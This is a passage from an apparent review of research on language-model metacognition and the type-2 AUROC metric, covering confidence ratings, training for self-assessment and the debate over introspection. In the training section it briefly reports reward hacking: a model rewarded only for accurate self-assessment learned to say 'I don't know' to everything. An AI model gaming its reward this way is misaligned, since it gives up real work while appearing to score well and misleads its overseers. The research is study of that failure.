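| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.522 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 92.6% | 0.518 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60.3% | 0.483 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 0.031 | −6.0 |

Larger areas mostly went with larger gains, as expected. The study's main aim was to validate a screening test that sorts models into "valid", "indeterminate" and "invalid". The 14 "valid" models had an average area of 0.624, against 0.357 for the three "invalid" ones (0.520 without DeepSeek-R1). This difference is weaker support for the screening test than it appears, because the test and the area both measure whether a model keeps its correct answers and withdraws its wrong ones.

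Several AUROCs are close to 0.5 because the models rarely withdrew an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and was right equally often on those it kept and those it withdrew. Qwen 80B Think withdrew five answers out of 524. Among the 14 "valid" models, those that kept more answers had lower AUROCs, with a rank correlation of −0.80. A low AUROC on this scale may therefore mean that a model's confidence does not track its errors, or only that two yes-or-no choices are too coarse a measure of its confidence.

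DeepSeek-R1 kept 18.1% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right, whereas 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right. A system that relied on these choices would show users mostly errors. If R1's choices were reversed, the area under the curve would be 0.969, the best in the study, so the model may have misread the options.

Pooling different tasks may also have contributed. The breakdown by question type gives R1 an area for only two of the six types, 0.504 and 0.000. If R1 made no errors on the other four, all 77 of its errors came from those two types, and the overall area largely reflects how its confidence differed between question types.

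Tied confidence scores also make the accuracy gains harder to interpret. When Gemma 3 1B answered only half the questions, its accuracy rose by 12.6 points, to 73%, although its AUROC was below 0.5. The most likely explanation is that many answers had the same score and the program chose among them by their order in the file, which could favour easier types of question. The study's explanation is the model's low overall accuracy, but a random half of the answers would still be only about 60% correct. The confidence ranking is also an unlikely cause, because if it had put a half that was 73% correct above a half that was 48% correct, the AUROC would be about 0.63 with ties inside each half.

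### Round numbers

Dai and Wang found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 repeatedly choose a few round numbers, so the problem of too few levels remains. The resulting ties limit type-2 AUROC less for GPT-5.2 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 rated 42.1% of its answers exactly 95 and was right on 85% of those, compared with 81% overall, so its type-2 AUROC could not exceed about 0.93.

Dai and Wang changed the ends of the rating scale to test whether the models were responding to it or just producing familiar numbers. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings were concentrated in part of the range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of the range.

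Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which gave all seven models in that comparison a higher M-ratio than the usual 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2 it rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and for LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. But they calculated these figures by counting ratings above a threshold as high confidence, and the same threshold covers different ratings on each scale. "Above 0.9" means 19 or 20 on the shorter scale and 91 to 100 on the longer one. Because ratings cluster, the results are also very sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 moves all of GPT-5.2's ratings of 95 from "high" to "low".

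The shorter scale may therefore have improved the ranking of answers, or it may only have moved the clusters to a better place relative to the threshold. Comparing the Type-2 AUROC on both scales would help show which happened, because that measure uses every threshold.

Token probabilities can also turn a model's yes-or-no judgment into a finer score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asks a model whether it knows the answer to a question, then divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the yes-or-no responses imply a type-2 AUROC of only 0.54, but the probabilities gave 0.67, so they contained information about the model's errors that was mostly lost in the one-word replies.

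### When a model makes almost no errors

More accurate models make fewer errors, which leaves less data for estimating type-2 AUROC. In Nazzal's August 2026 comparison of OpenAI models, the type-2 AUROCs that could be estimated ranged from 0.644 to 0.919, but the 0.786 for gpt-4.1-mini is based on only four errors. Moving one of those errors from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower that value by 0.25.

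The newest model, gpt-5.5, made no errors in 108 trials, so its type-2 AUROC is undefined. It may still err on such cases. If the trials were independent, a model with a 2.7% error rate would have a 5% chance of getting them all right. But the trials were 36 cases with three wordings each, so the error rate could plausibly be as high as 8%.

Nazzal suggests also measuring how confidence responds to the evidence, which doesn't require any errors. The confidence of gpt-5.5 still varied with the strength and quality of the evidence. For gpt-4.1-nano, the analysis revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in its type-2 AUROC of 0.876. Leaving out information lowered its confidence by 4.8 points, but conflicting information had almost no effect. Five of its seven errors came from cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease and conflicting signs of depression. It was right in 44% of those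 trials, but its average confidence was 73%.

In the second experiment of *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, more than half of the 9,600 possible values of gamma were undefined because the model's accuracy or confidence did not vary.

Harder questions would produce more errors, although the area may then not hold for the questions that users ask.

### Training a model to judge itself

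*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* tried to improve self-assessment directly. Each round makes 32 copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. Every copy answers a set of trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, reports whether it knows the answer to each. For each question, a copy earns two points if it claimed to know the answer and was correct, none if it claimed to know and was wrong, and one point otherwise. The model's weights then move towards those of the highest-scoring copies, and the process runs for 750 rounds.

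The reward includes points for correct answers because, when it depended only on accurate self-assessment, the model in one run learned to reply "I don't know" to everything, which made its self-assessments easy to get right.

The paper also trained the same models with an existing method for improving calibration:

| Qwen2.5 model | Area, original | Area, calibration training | Area, new method | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new method |
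|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.751 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| 3 billion | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.755 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| 7 billion | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.747 | 50.4% | 60.7% |

Calibration training cut the smallest model's expected calibration error from 80.4% to 7.8% but raised its type-2 AUROC by only 0.027. The new method improved the ranking more at every model size. The comparison is cleanest for the smallest model because its accuracy barely changed. The two larger models became much more accurate, so their type-2 AUROCs before and after training are calculated from quite different sets of errors.

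Part of the improvement came from making better use of information the model already had. For the smallest model, training raised the AUROC computed from its yes-or-no responses from 0.54 to 0.67, and the AUROC computed from its underlying probabilities from 0.67 to 0.75. Its yes-or-no responses after training were therefore about as informative as its probabilities had been before.

What the models learned is less clear. Each model judges whether it knows an answer from the question alone, without seeing what it wrote. It could check whether the fact is in its memory, or it could learn that questions about obscure people are usually hard. The paper tries to rule out such shortcuts in several ways:

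- With a new instruction to say "I don't know" when appropriate, the 3-billion-parameter model's decisions to answer or decline matched its correctness 78% of the time, up from 60%.
- Type 2 d′ also rose on three other sets of English questions and on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish.
- The smallest model first learned facts about invented events, then trained on ordinary trivia. Its Type 2 d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

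These results make it unlikely that the models only learned quirks of one prompt or one question set. The models could still be relying on general cues to difficulty, such as an obscure name, which is a sign of a hard question in any trivia set and often in any language. Type 2 d′ also depends on how readily a model says "yes", which changed a great deal. The 3-billion-parameter model went from claiming to know 18% of the answers to claiming to know 51%.

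The test with invented events looks the most convincing because general knowledge about famous and obscure topics should not help, but it may still allow the shortcut it was meant to exclude, which is predicting success from whether a question is familiar. The model had trained on half of the question-answer pairs, and its accuracy rose from 1% to 52%, which suggests that the test included both halves. If so, the questions it could answer were largely the ones it had seen before, and recognising them would be enough to predict success.

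A more direct test would use one model's self-assessments to predict another model's errors on the same questions. If the 3-billion-parameter model's "yes" responses predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's successes as well as the smaller model's own, they would mostly reflect how difficult the questions are. The paper already has both models' answers to the same trivia questions, so this test would need little extra work.

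### The dispute over the word "metacognition"

Many researchers who measure Type 2 AUROC make modest claims about metacognition. Nazzal uses "metacognition" only for behaviour, meaning that a model's confidence varies with the evidence and with whether its answers are correct. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* takes no position on whether models really monitor themselves, and argues that for managing risk it only matters whether their confidence predicts their errors. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* compares its approach to animal research, which also uses Type 2 measures without assuming that animals reflect on their own minds.

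Critics object that the word "introspection" suggests more than confidence that tracks errors, because people judging their own answers seem to have information that an onlooker lacks. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argued that a model's account of how it had written a poem or story was not an example of introspection, but that a model correctly inferring its own temperature setting was a minimal one.

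*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the temperature test with more prompts and settings, and added a comparison with other models. Models were no better at reporting their own temperature than at estimating another model's from its text. They could apparently recognise high-temperature writing, which an outsider can do too.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence on other kinds of self-knowledge mixed. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes work by Song and colleagues, who found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

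There is some evidence that language models lack special access to whether their own answers are correct, which is the kind of judgment Type-2 AUROC evaluates. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictors trained on many models' past answers did about as well as probes of the model itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests where models classify their own internal states. The correct labels were largely predictable from the input, and performance fell to the baseline once the researchers removed that correlation.

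Even a model that beat every outside predictor might not be introspecting in the strong sense used in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which requires the report to come from a state that represents another state of the model. A simpler process could produce the same confidence ratings. The paper therefore calls for evidence about the mechanism, which is more feasible to get for language models than for people because researchers can observe all of a model's computations.

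A type-2 AUROC of 0.75 supports using the word in its behavioural sense, if the grading is sound. To count as evidence of privileged access, it would have to be shown that the model predicts its own errors better than an outsider could from the same question and answer.
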